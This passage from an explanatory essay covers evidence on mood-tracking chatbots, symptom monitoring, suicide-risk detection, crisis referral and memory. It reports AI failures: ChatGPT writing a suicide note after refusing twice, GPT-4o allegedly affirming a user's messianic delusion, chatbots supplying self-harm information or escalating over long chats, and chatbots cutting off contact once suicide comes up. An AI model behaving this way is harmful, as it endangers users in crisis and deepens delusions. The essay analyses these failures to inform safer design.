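Tieleman and colleagues want passive symptom monitoring, in which the system estimates severity from ordinary conversation without asking the user anything. Their strongest argument is that it could help people who are getting worse and have stopped filling in questionnaires. A summary of themes may do little for someone who doesn't look at it, whereas a rising severity estimate could prompt a human review or a recommendation to seek care. They point out that 88% of their model's estimates fell within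 one severity band of the questionnaire score, but a program that rated every test user "moderately severe" would have achieved 80%.

Jewell calls memory in clinical care "a clinical function" because it lets a clinician see whether the same moderate stress is easing or getting worse. Jewell also wants clinicians to oversee the patterns a system infers.

Neither camp wants a chatbot to diagnose anyone, but they disagree about whether it should assess Ruth's symptoms and act on that assessment, or only show her what is in her record.

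### Does self-monitoring make people more aware?

*Self-monitoring Using Mobile Phones in the Early Stages of Adolescent Depression* (Kauer, Reid and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea long before chatbots had memory. General practitioners in Victoria, Australia, referred people aged 14 to 24 with at least mild emotional or mental health problems, and the analysis covered 114 of them. Researchers lent them phones that prompted them to record entries several times a day for two to four weeks. Both groups recorded their everyday activities, sleep, exercise and diet, and all but the comparison group also recorded their mood, stressful events, and alcohol and cannabis use. Everyone then reviewed their data with their doctor.

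| Average score, from the start to the six-week follow-up | Recorded mood and stress | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional self-awareness (0–132) | 61.6 to 68.9 | 61.1 to 62.2 |
| Depression (0–42) | 20.4 to 13.5 | 19.4 to 12.5 |
| Brooding (0–20) | 14.0 to 11.7 | 12.8 to 11.2 |

Awareness rose more in the group that recorded mood. Depression scores fell by 6.9 points in both groups, so recording mood on top of meals and sleep made no visible difference to them.

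Kauer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that self-monitoring reduces depression by way of self-awareness. They base this on a mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate change and a part that does not:

total effect = (effect of monitoring on awareness × effect of awareness on depression) + remaining effect.

In their model, awareness grew 0.676 points a week faster with monitoring, and each additional point a week was associated with depression scores falling 0.902 points a week faster. The effect of monitoring through awareness was therefore 0.676 × (−0.902), or about −0.61 points a week. The remaining effect was +0.59, so the two almost cancel, which fits the identical falls in the table. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect through awareness ran from −5.6 to −0.003, barely excluding zero, and the interval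 for the remaining effect included zero.

It is also unclear whether greater self-awareness reduced depression or the reverse. The researchers could randomly assign people to record their mood, but not to become more self-aware. People whose depression improved for other reasons may have then found their feelings easier to understand, which would produce the same association.

*A collaborative realist review of remote measurement technologies for depression*, which covers young people, reports the same split across more studies. Self-monitoring consistently raised emotional self-awareness more than the comparison conditions did, but the technologies' overall effect on depression was inconclusive. Self-monitoring also made people more willing to seek help and more likely to do so. That may be the more important result for a tool that leaves judgement to clinicians, because such a tool does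 little good if its users never see one.

In *The Clinical Impacts of Mobile Mood-Monitoring in Young People*, some patients reported no better understanding of their moods. In *Smartphone-Based Monitoring of Objective and Subjective Data in Affective Disorders*, however, 16 of 21 people interviewed after tracking their moods by phone said it had improved their insight into their illness. These self-reports can't show whether people's understanding was correct or merely felt right. PAIR's users felt understood whether or not its estimates were accurate, and a pattern that Ruth finds convincing could also be wrong.

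### Does it improve symptoms?

A series of Danish trials in bipolar disorder offers a harder test, because the researchers measured symptoms over months. *Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2015) reports the first trial, MONARCA I, which assigned 78 patients either to daily self-monitoring with feedback from clinicians or to ordinary smartphone use. After six months, monitoring had no significant effect on depression or mania. Depression scores on a standard clinical rating scale were about two points higher, meaning worse, with monitoring (95% interval −0.13 to 4.17), though that difference could be chance.

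*The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (2019) reports on MONARCA II, which followed 129 patients for nine months. The difference in depression shrank to 0.61 points (interval −0.77 to 2.00). Patients who monitored themselves reported a better quality of life and less stress, but they knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. In secondary analyses, they had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones.

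Both trials therefore gave hints that monitoring may help with mania but prolong depression. In *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions*, the plan for a further trial, the same group said that future versions should try to reduce rumination and negative processing bias, the tendency to notice and dwell on bad things. That trial, *Reducing the rate of psychiatric re-admissions in bipolar disorder* (2021), followed 98 patients after they left hospital. Patients with daily monitoring were readmitted at 1.05 times the rate of those without it, which is effectively no difference.

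*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) combined eight trials with 1,230 participants. It left out trials shorter than three months, including the Australian one. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and negative numbers favour monitoring.

| Outcome | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
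| Mania, in bipolar disorder | 873 | −0.16 | −0.34 to 0.01 |
| Depression, in bipolar disorder | 873 | −0.08 | −0.31 to 0.15 |
| Depression without bipolar disorder, at 6 months | 268 | −0.21 | −0.54 to 0.12 |
| Depression without bipolar disorder, at 12 months | 262 | −0.25 | −0.49 to 0.00 |

(The abstract prints the mania effect without its minus sign, but the interval shows that it must be negative.)

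Even the largest of these effects, 0.25 standard deviations, is small. If PHQ-9 scores varied as much as they did among Ash's users, it would be about 1.6 points, well short of the 5 that clinicians usually count as meaningful. The effects are also hard to attribute to tracking alone, because in the three Danish trials a nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be deteriorating, and other programmes added discussion forums or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy.

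The same caution applies to the more hopeful results of LiveWell, an American self-management app with daily check-ins that researchers tested on 205 people with bipolar disorder. According to MDedge, co-investigator Evan Goulding said the app may reduce the recurrence of mood episodes and improve some aspects of quality of life. But LiveWell also helped people manage their medication, sleep and routine, any of which could explain a benefit.

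The evidence therefore supports only a weak form of the premise that awareness helps people. Many people learn something about themselves from tracking their mood, and some become more likely to seek help, but the trials don't show that tracking reliably improves mood. A company can reasonably offer Ruth a mood chart as information, but has no good basis for offering it as a treatment.

### When tracking makes people feel worse

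An average effect can be near zero even when some people benefit and others are harmed. Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, looked for harms in 77 studies of people with depression or bipolar disorder. Only 15 of the studies reported adverse events. In the pooled results, about 4% of participants had an adverse event that could plausibly have come from monitoring, and about 2% reported a worse mood.

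Those percentages are unreliable. Studies mostly reported harms as dropout numbers, so they missed anyone who felt worse but stayed in the study. The percentages may also include harms the apps didn't cause, because depression and bipolar disorder sometimes get worse on their own and the review could not establish what caused the events.

Interviews give a better idea of how the harm happens. *The user experience of ambulatory assessment and mood monitoring in depression* found 11 papers on negative psychological effects, and in all of them some participants described having to confront their worsening mood or anxiety. Some people felt foreboding when warned of a possible dip in mood, and feared that the warning itself would bring it on. Others skipped the questions when they felt low, then felt guilty about it. One person found it demotivating to be reminded every morning of poor sleep.

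Participants in two of the papers reported worry or rumination after recording a low mood. Yet in the Australian trial, brooding fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Most likely, tracking leads some people to brood but doesn't increase brooding on average. A chatbot may be riskier than a phone diary, though, because it can bring up the pattern in conversation when Ruth is thinking about something else.

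### Feedback to clinicians

Tieleman and colleagues and Jewell both support their case with research on psychotherapy, including a 2021 meta-analysis by Kim de Jong and colleagues. The meta-analysis covers therapy in which patients regularly complete questionnaires and the therapist sees whether they are progressing as expected. Tieleman and colleagues cite the work as evidence that such feedback can reduce deterioration and dropout, and Jewell adds that it improves outcomes.

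This kind of feedback goes to a therapist who already knows Ruth, has another session booked and can change the treatment if she is not improving. If a chatbot shows Ruth the same graph when she has no therapist, she has to work out for herself what it means and what to do about it. The psychotherapy research therefore provides little evidence about showing patterns to users who are on their own. It also relies on questionnaires that patients filled in, not on scores that software inferred from chats.

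Clinical feedback doesn't always help, either. In *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*, Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues report the SmartBipolar trial, which ran from 2021 to 2025 and compared three versions of daily monitoring in 201 people who had lived with bipolar disorder for more than two years. One group received cognitive behavioural therapy material and feedback from clinicians, another received only the material, and the third only recorded their moods. After six months, mood instability didn't differ between the groups (estimated difference 0, interval −0.16 to 0.16), and neither did other patient-reported outcomes, including depression, mania and quality of life.

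Everyone in SmartBipolar tracked their mood, so the trial can't show whether tracking helps or harms. It tested whether feedback from clinicians adds anything, and found no sign that it does. Patients knew which version they had, but this would more often create a false benefit than hide a real one. A more plausible explanation for this result is that all the patients were already in specialised outpatient care, where clinicians may have learned little from the app that they would not have heard at the next appointment. Feedback might matter more where clinicians rarely see their patients.

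### Showing people changes in their thinking

Awareness feedback can cover more than mood and sleep. *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes Thought-GPS, a system that points out changes in how someone is thinking about a problem. The user first names a difficult situation, what would be different if it improved, and the feeling they want to address. A chatbot then guides them through cognitive restructuring, in which they examine a distressing thought and look for a more balanced one. The chatbot is instructed to act as a guide to reflection, not a clinician, and to use non-diagnostic language.

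As the user types, the software looks for five things: noticing a thought, recognising a biased pattern, checking the facts, finding a balanced view and choosing a next step. When it detects one, a card lights up beside the chat. The card quotes the user's words, links to where they appear and explains the choice under the heading "Why this may indicate progress".

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 30 US adults to Thought-GPS or to the same chatbot with a plain summary and no cards. Each person had one session of about an hour while a researcher watched. People with the cards were clearer about how they might change. Their odds of giving a higher rating on that question were about five times the control group's, though the 95% interval ran from 1.2 to 27. Their anxiety also fell more during the session, but the results for mood and stress were inconclusive.

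These results are encouraging but preliminary. Xu and colleagues analysed 19 questionnaire items separately and report a clear difference on six, some of which may be due to chance. They did not follow up to see whether anyone's thinking or behaviour changed later. A clinical psychologist on the team reviewed the categories and what the system detected, but the team did not do a full validation. The design is also biased, because all five categories are kinds of progress and Thought-GPS had no way to report that a conversation had made none. People may have felt less anxious simply because they kept reading on screen that they were doing well.

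Participants distinguished progress in the conversation from progress in their lives. One felt they had a plan but had not moved towards their goal. Several wanted to compare sessions over weeks or months, which a single session can't offer. Another participant, who had run out of money and was borrowing from friends, objected when the system treated this mainly as a pattern of thinking. This case shows that missing context is a problem for awareness feedback as well as for diagnosis, because the software had to classify the thought.

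### Objections to stopping at description

A chart implies a judgement, because someone chose to count Ruth's mentions of sleep rather than of her brother, to cover six conversations rather than sixty, and to show her the result. Selection alone can make accurate counts misleading. Suppose the software counts ten unrelated topics and Ruth mentions each of them in 30% of her conversations. The chance that any given topic comes up in at least four of her last six conversations is about 7%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 52%. If the system shows her whichever topic reaches four of six, she has about an even chance of seeing a "pattern" when nothing has changed.

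This shows that description is not neutral, but it doesn't undermine the case for preferring description to diagnosis. Ruth can still check a count, and the designers can show her their choices. They can fix the topics and the period in advance or let her pick them, and they can state in the message that it covers one of ten topics.

Users may also diagnose themselves. A chart of 14 low days in a row will suggest depression to anyone who has read that the diagnosis requires two weeks of symptoms. Hiding the chart wouldn't prevent this, because Ruth can count her own bad days. Suspecting depression is often a good reason to see a doctor, but she may treat the suspicion as settled and overlook another cause, such as a thyroid problem or a new medicine. The chatbot can reduce that risk by telling her what the record leaves out and that low mood and tiredness have several common causes. The trials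 described here did not measure how often people diagnose themselves from such charts, so the size of the risk is still unknown.

The objection about withholding a serious concern is harder to answer. If Ruth is sleeping three hours a night and feeling wonderful, as in the earlier example of possible mania, "Your mood ratings have gone up" would be accurate but would leave out the warning she needs. General assistants may already fail to give such warnings. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT directed people to professional help in 16.9% of health-related conversations with users above the depression cut-off and 16.0% of those with other users, even though the first group disclosed more and sought support more often.

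A chatbot can raise the concern with Ruth without naming a disorder: "You've slept about three hours a night for ten days and said you aren't tired. A change like that is worth discussing with a doctor this week." This is good advice, but it goes beyond awareness feedback because it makes a claim about Ruth's health and recommends that she act on it. The argument for only describing patterns therefore needs an exception for serious concerns, separate from any rules for an immediate crisis. Designers can keep the exception narrow by basing it on what Ruth reported, such as hours of sleep, rather than on a severity score she can't check.

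A disclaimer doesn't change what a message conveys. If the chatbot writes that Ruth's pattern "matches depression" and adds that this is not a diagnosis, she will remember the word "depression". Thought-GPS suggests that milder hedges also have little effect. Its cards said only that a statement "may" indicate progress, yet one participant described them as "evidence-based" and another said that the highlights increased their trust.

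The best reply is to accept the point and restrict the finding itself instead of adding a caveat to it. A developer can test the wording by showing it to users and asking what it tells them about their health. If many answer that they are depressed, the wording has failed, even if the word "depression" never appears. (Regulators have their own tests of wording, which a later section covers.)

### One finding at four strengths

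The same few weeks of conversation could lead to any of the messages below, but each needs different evidence.

| What Ruth might read | Evidence the system would need |
|---|---|
| "You mentioned poor sleep in four of your last six conversations." | The four dated passages, and a check that she meant her own sleep and wasn't joking |
| "You've been sleeping worse this month than last month." | Answers to the same question about sleep at set times in both months, few gaps, and a difference larger than her usual variation |
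| "Your symptoms of depression seem to have increased. It would be worth seeing someone for an assessment." | Repeated questionnaires with a reliable change between them, or a model that researchers have validated on changes within the same person |
| "Your depression is getting worse." | A clinician's diagnosis, a reliable worsening since then, and a clinician's view that nothing else explains it |

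More mentions of a problem do not necessarily mean it has got worse. Suppose Ruth mentioned poor sleep in four of six conversations, up from two of the previous six. If her six mentions had fallen at random across the 12 conversations, at least four would have landed in the later half about 28% of the time, so the increase could be due to chance. Mentions also depend on what the chatbot asks. If it stored "poor sleep" in March and has raised the subject ever since, the count will rise even if she is sleeping as well as before. Asking her on the same days each week how many hours she slept avoids that problem.

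The system can claim that a user's symptoms of depression have increased only if it measures depression as a whole, not just sleep, and the score has risen by more than the measure's margin of error.

A chatbot cannot justify telling a user "your depression is getting worse" if no clinician has diagnosed depression, however much tracking data it has. The phrase implies that the user has the disorder and that it caused the change. Even an accurately measured 10-point rise in the user's score could follow a bereavement or a change of medication. If the user does have a diagnosis, the chatbot can mention it with its source and date, report the change in scores, and suggest showing both to the person treating them.

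### Uncertainty, correction and the choice not to look

Ruth can judge uncertainty better from a count with its total than from words like "may" or "seems". If the message says "you mentioned poor sleep in four of your last six conversations" instead of "you often sleep badly", she can see how little evidence there is. If those six were a random sample of her conversations, the true share that mention poor sleep could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The message should also mention gaps, such as the 11 evenings that month when she didn't write. If the system inferred her mood from her wording, it should label the figure as its own estimate.

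Xu and colleagues' participants valued being able to trace a claim to its source. One said that after reading a card they would go back to the conversation to remind themselves what they had said. Participants could also respond to each detected moment with "Agree", "Not sure" or "Disagree" buttons, but only two used them. In interviews nobody reported disagreeing with a marker, though politeness towards the researcher may partly explain this. PAIR's users rarely made corrections either, so developers can't assume that users agree with a claim because they haven't corrected it.

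Correction probably works better as part of the conversation than as a button. After describing the pattern, the chatbot could ask, "What was going on at the time?" The user could then mention a neighbour's building work, for example, whereas "Does that sound right?" mainly invites a yes. The answer then has to change what the chatbot detects later. In Thought-GPS, clicking "Disagree" did not affect what the system detected next. That is acceptable in a one-hour study, but in a tool that Ruth uses for a year, the same mistake could return every week.

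Jewell proposes that users should have control over a chatbot's long-term memory. They should be able to see what the system has stored, correct or delete single memories, clear all the patterns it has inferred, and pause collection. They should also be able to find out why a memory came up when it did, and to consent separately to different types of memory. Jewell doesn't claim that Yuna offers these controls.

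Some people would prefer not to see their patterns at all. In the interview research, some people with depression avoided looking at their targets when there was no improvement, fearing it would make them feel worse. Users also wanted to record what kept them well instead of what made them ill. An unrequested message about a bad month could harm such users even if its numbers are all correct.

A chatbot can therefore ask before it shows a pattern for the first time, and let people choose which subjects to see, so that Ruth could see patterns in her sleep but not her mood. She should also be able to choose when to see them. About half of Thought-GPS users wanted feedback during the conversation and about half wanted it afterwards, and some found the cards distracted them from what they were trying to say.

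If Ruth hides her mood chart, she may assume that the chatbot has stopped estimating her mood, when it has only stopped showing her the results. Before she changes the setting, it should be clear whether it turns off the tracking or only the display, and whether the chatbot will still raise serious concerns.

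## Responding when the history suggests danger

Suppose Ruth has four worse weeks. In the first, she stops mentioning her swimming. In the second, she writes that her brother has enough to worry about without her. In the third, she asks for help with an email handing her projects to a colleague. In the fourth, sounding calmer, she asks how to find a permanent home for her cat. These messages could come from someone about to take a job abroad or from someone planning to end her life. A chatbot that considers each message on its own would simply help with the email and the cat.

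### Why each message can look ordinary

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that the danger in chatbot use often has no single tipping point. A minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Some deteriorate without the user or the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe, because the harm lies in lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and a growing preoccupation with the chatbot. Most safety tests grade one reply, or the last reply in a short script. Newer tests often run for five turns, while a user's decline can span hundreds of exchanges. Morrin and colleagues want tests to report when the first warning sign appears, how the chatbot comes to agree more with the user, and whether it offers help early and keeps offering it.

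There is some evidence that chatbots get worse as a conversation goes on. In 810 simulated conversations, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that concerning chatbot behaviour increased with each turn on average. Individual conversations followed four patterns: some hardly escalated, some escalated gradually, some jumped after the first turn and stayed high, and some rose and then recovered. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations. A reply with one risk factor tended to contain others, and the same risk factor tended to recur in the next reply. Detecting a risk factor in one reply is therefore weak evidence of harm, but detecting risk factors in several consecutive replies is more informative.

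Both studies looked within single conversations, so neither tests the claim about weeks. Even *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of real conversations for suicide risk that a detector had missed, judged each session separately and used earlier ones only as background. Such an audit could miss a pattern spread thinly over four weeks, like Ruth's.

A chatbot can misjudge risk even when it reads the whole history. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Ruth's four-week history is a good reason to ask her a question, but the chatbot can't infer her answer from it.

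### Sophie Rottenberg and Michael Lines

Sophie Rottenberg, an American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had used ChatGPT for months, mostly for tasks such as recipes and job applications, but also as a therapist called Harry. She told it about suicidal thoughts that her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know about. It advised her to seek professional help and gave her a crisis line number. Her mother, Laura Reiley, says ChatGPT never assessed how likely she was to act on those thoughts. It twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one when she asked a third time.

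Reiley's daughter stated the danger, so recognizing it didn't require finding a pattern. The case shows that a chatbot can receive months of such disclosures while nobody who could intervene knows of them. The log of nearly 1,800 pages doesn't show what the system retained from one conversation to the next. Reiley believes her daughter would have confided in someone if the chatbot had not been there. That is plausible, but one case can't establish it.

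Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 and later sued OpenAI. Deccan Chronicle's *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions* reports his central claim that ChatGPT lacked safeguards for users with mental illness and made his disorder worse. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that he had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication by autumn 2024. After a manic episode in February 2025, he came to believe he was Jesus Christ. When he wrote that he feared he was "just in a crazy delusion", the GPT-4o model allegedly answered that doubt was part of the journey, and later spoke to him as Jesus.

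The complaint also alleges that OpenAI turned memory on by default, that the system built a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" of Lines, and that it used this profile to keep him engaged when the same information should have triggered safeguards. Brinsa reports in *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* that OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filing, but had not answered the specific claims by September 2026. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks readers to reserve judgement on such lawsuits in general because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

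If the quoted messages are accurate and representative, Lines had disclosed enough for the system to urge him to see a doctor, but it encouraged the delusion instead. The messages don't show that saved memory was responsible. As Brinsa notes, the context within one chat is different from saved memory, and a model can agree with a delusion that appears in the current chat. Memory-induced sycophancy is a possible cause, but establishing it would require recovering the text the model received in March 2025 and rerunning the messages with and without the stored material.

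### How many people are in danger

When the system notices possible danger, a safe response is to ask about it directly, stop routine coaching, offer crisis resources, involve a person if the service has one on duty, and decide what to keep on record, roughly in that order. Software can attempt most of this alone, but judging how likely someone is to act requires a clinician.

Danger is hard to notice partly because it is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the rates had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week in the first group and 630,000 in the second,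 with some people in both.

NPR was still using the October 2025 rates for its own estimates in September 2026. Many people never mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, so the rates don't measure how common those thoughts are. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures substantially.

Suppose a hypothetical detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and it checks a million users in a week. At a prevalence of 0.15%, 1,500 of them have had a conversation that should raise an alert. The detector catches 1,350 and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which adds 9,985 false alarms. The share of alerts that are right is

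1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) = 11.9%.

About seven out of eight alerts are wrong, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of the people who are not in danger. These false alarms also make the prevalence hard to measure. The detector flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. If its specificity were off by a tenth of a percentage point, it would flag about 1,000 more or fewer people, a large error when only 1,500 people are actually in danger.

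### False alarms and missed cases

The company can choose a stricter or a broader detector. The figures below are invented, but any detector faces this kind of trade-off.

| Detector | People found | People missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (sensitivity 60%, specificity 99.95%) | 900 | 600 | 499 | 64% |
| Middle (90%, 99%) | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
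| Broad (98%, 95%) | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 3% |

The middle detector finds 450 more people than the strict one, with about 21 extra false alarms for each additional person found. The broad detector finds another 120 people, with about 333 extra false alarms for each.

A missed case can end in a death, but how many false alarms are acceptable still depends on what an alert sets off. The middle detector produces 7.4 false alarms for every correct one, so an automatic response is worthwhile only if its benefit to a person in danger is more than 7.4 times its harm to a person who isn't. A kind question about suicidal thoughts should pass that test easily. Sending the police to someone's home may not, and people who have been through that may stop telling the chatbot anything. Morrin and colleagues warn that even milder safeguards can drive users away if they interrupt too often.

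Having people review every alert is also unrealistic at this scale. With 900 million weekly users, the middle detector would raise about 10.2 million alerts a week. Spending five minutes on each would require roughly 21,000 full-time reviewers.

A user's history can make an alert more reliable. Suppose that 5% of people who disclosed suicidal thoughts last month have a conversation this week that should raise an alert. In that group, 83% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. A system can therefore reasonably respond to a weaker signal from someone with such a history. But it shouldn't require a stronger signal from everyone else, because a person who has never disclosed anything may still be in danger.

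### How well chatbots judge suicide risk

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found that chatbots mostly responded appropriately when risk was lowest or highest but failed to distinguish the levels in between. The largest study collected 9,000 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions that experts had sorted by risk. All three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk questions directly, but they were about as likely to answer low-, medium- and high-risk questions directly as very-low-risk ones. Two of them gave information that could help someone harm themselves.

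In another study, three chatbots assessed cases involving military veterans. They rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high, much as Ash's model pulled its depression scores towards the average. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. That would catch everyone in danger, but a clinician couldn't use it to decide whom to see first.

Commercial mental health apps did no better in a simulated crisis. Researchers tested 29, and none responded adequately. Fifteen met a more relaxed standard and 14 failed completely, often because they could not provide emergency contact information.

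The review by Elbarbary and colleagues gives good reason to require testing before chatbots are released. Its evidence doesn't support their stronger conclusion that clinical design, not the underlying technology, determines whether a chatbot is safe, because the studies used different tests. The clinically designed Jaspr Health app did well in a small randomized trial in hospital emergency departments, where staff were already present, while the 29 commercial apps were tested on scripted crises with nobody there to help.

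The models in the review are also old, the newest being GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In October 2025, OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It scored 91% of the responses as complying with the company's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, a known weakness of earlier models. Part of the remaining difficulty is that clinicians disagree about what a good reply is. When they judged whether replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

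*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test closer to the problem Ruth presents. Clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The simulated patients were at four levels of risk and varied in how openly they disclosed it. But each conversation had at most 20 turns, so the test still didn't cover danger that emerges over weeks.

Clinicians can't predict suicide reliably either. Elbarbary and colleagues cite a review in which established clinical scales had positive predictive values as low as 5.5%. In another review, most of the 17 statistical models had positive predictive values of 1% or less for deaths by suicide. A clinician's main advantage over a detector is therefore that they can follow up by asking further questions, noticing hesitation, arranging care and seeing the person again the next day.

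### Asking directly and stopping the coaching

When Ruth asks about her cat, the chatbot could reply, "You've been handing over your work, and now you're finding a home for your cat. Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" Research on screening has not found that asking this gives people the idea of suicide. The question should be direct, because a person can easily answer a vaguer one, such as "Are you feeling safe?", without revealing anything.

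The question also works as a second test. Suppose the middle detector flags 11,335 people, and 80% of those in the danger it is meant to detect say yes, as do 2% of the others. Then 1,080 people in that danger and about 200 others would say yes, so 84% of the remaining alerts would be right. However, 270 people in danger would say no. Among everyone who said no, the risk would still be 2.7%, about 18 times that of an average user. If Ruth says she is moving to Lisbon, the chatbot should believe her and help with the cat, but it shouldn't rule out returning to the subject later.

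If she says yes, the chatbot should put the coaching aside. Rottenberg had asked ChatGPT to help her design a morning routine, and it gave her one with several options under each heading. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said the chatbot was responding to the request and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have discussed the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before it. When Rottenberg disclosed such thoughts, ChatGPT gave her a six-step plan. Her mother thinks the plan was easy to ignore because it was a long list of bullet points.

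A chatbot can ask Whiteside's questions, but it takes clinical judgement to decide from the answers whether Ruth can safely wait until Monday for an appointment. Without a clinician, the software should not tell her that her risk is low, and should encourage her to speak to someone who can assess it.

A chatbot can stop coaching and refuse to give dangerous information while still talking with the user. Some chatbots refuse to continue once suicide comes up, which Morrin and colleagues compare to a therapist walking out of the room. They cite research linking premature endings in psychotherapy to worse outcomes, and studies of crisis lines in which people often improved while they were still in contact. They accept that this evidence doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule does harm.

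### Crisis lines and other people

A chatbot can offer a crisis line without a clinician of its own, because the line has trained staff. In the United States, people can call or text 988. Elsewhere, the chatbot must give the local number. If someone is in immediate danger, it should direct them to emergency services. These referrals are the easiest step to automate, yet ChatGPT referred users with more severe depression to professional help hardly more often than those with milder depression.

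Giving someone a crisis line number may not be enough. ChatGPT told Rottenberg about 988, and nobody knows whether she called. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained person. A chatbot can at least ask Ruth whether she will call now, and keep talking with her while she decides. It can also help her tell someone she knows. Whiteside thought ChatGPT missed the chance to do this, because it never explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or helped her find the words.

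OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name another adult they know as a contact. That person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways the user could start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the exchange, and OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in.

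Human review protects against the false alarms in the earlier example, but an hour can be too long in an emergency. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the feature is not an emergency service or a substitute for mental health care. The contact may also be asleep or not know what to do.

The feature also helps only people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither its reporter nor several other users had been told about the feature, and that the setup process for a new account didn't mention it. It did not work in voice mode. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. People in Whiteside's focus groups, who had experience of suicidal thoughts, liked the idea of choosing someone in advance, while they could think clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could persuade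 people who, like Rottenberg, had never told anyone, since people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others.

Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the chat, which requires a staffed service. A clinic that supervises its own chatbot could provide one for its patients, but when no staff are on duty, the chatbot has to tell users so and direct them to a crisis line.

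### What to keep after a crisis

A chatbot that keeps no record of earlier conversations could miss the connection between a disclosure on Monday and a seemingly harmless question on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI stores them for a limited but unspecified time, separately from the memory it uses for personalization.

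In OpenAI's tests, the updates increased safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% when risk emerged across several conversations and by 50% in long single conversations. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That could mean that most contained a small error, or that about one in six scored the minimum of 1 and the rest were perfect. An error in a note about suicide could make the chatbot respond too cautiously to someone for weeks, or cause it to underestimate their risk.

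As with Ruth's sleep, the note should record a dated event and not a trait. "On 12 March, Ruth said she was having thoughts of suicide and agreed to call her brother" is more useful than "Ruth is suicidal" because it gives the chatbot something specific to follow up in the next conversation. The note should also record whether the chatbot asked her directly and when the note expires. A note that expires too soon would defeat its purpose, but an old one could affect the chatbot's replies long after she has recovered. Clinicians and developers should set the expiry period in advance, and OpenAI says mental health experts helped it do so.

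The record should also affect how quickly the chatbot returns to giving advice. In simulations by Min and colleagues, the assistant's advice matched users' readiness less well after a crisis than in comparable stretches of conversation without one, mainly because it recommended next steps too early. This happened most often when recovery had stalled. If Ruth comes back two days later and writes only that she is tired, the chatbot should ask whether she reached her brother and how the thoughts have been since, before it mentions sleep.

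## Judging whether continued use helps or creates dependence

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings will never have a crisis for it to detect. If Ruth writes to one most evenings for a year, it is harder to judge whether the habit helps her than whether she is in crisis. She might feel better after every conversation but be no better overall after a year. Or she might recover but no longer be able to get through a bad evening without opening the app.

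Researchers can measure benefit by comparing people who use a chatbot with similar people who don't. Dependence is harder to measure because researchers need to know what the conversations have replaced.

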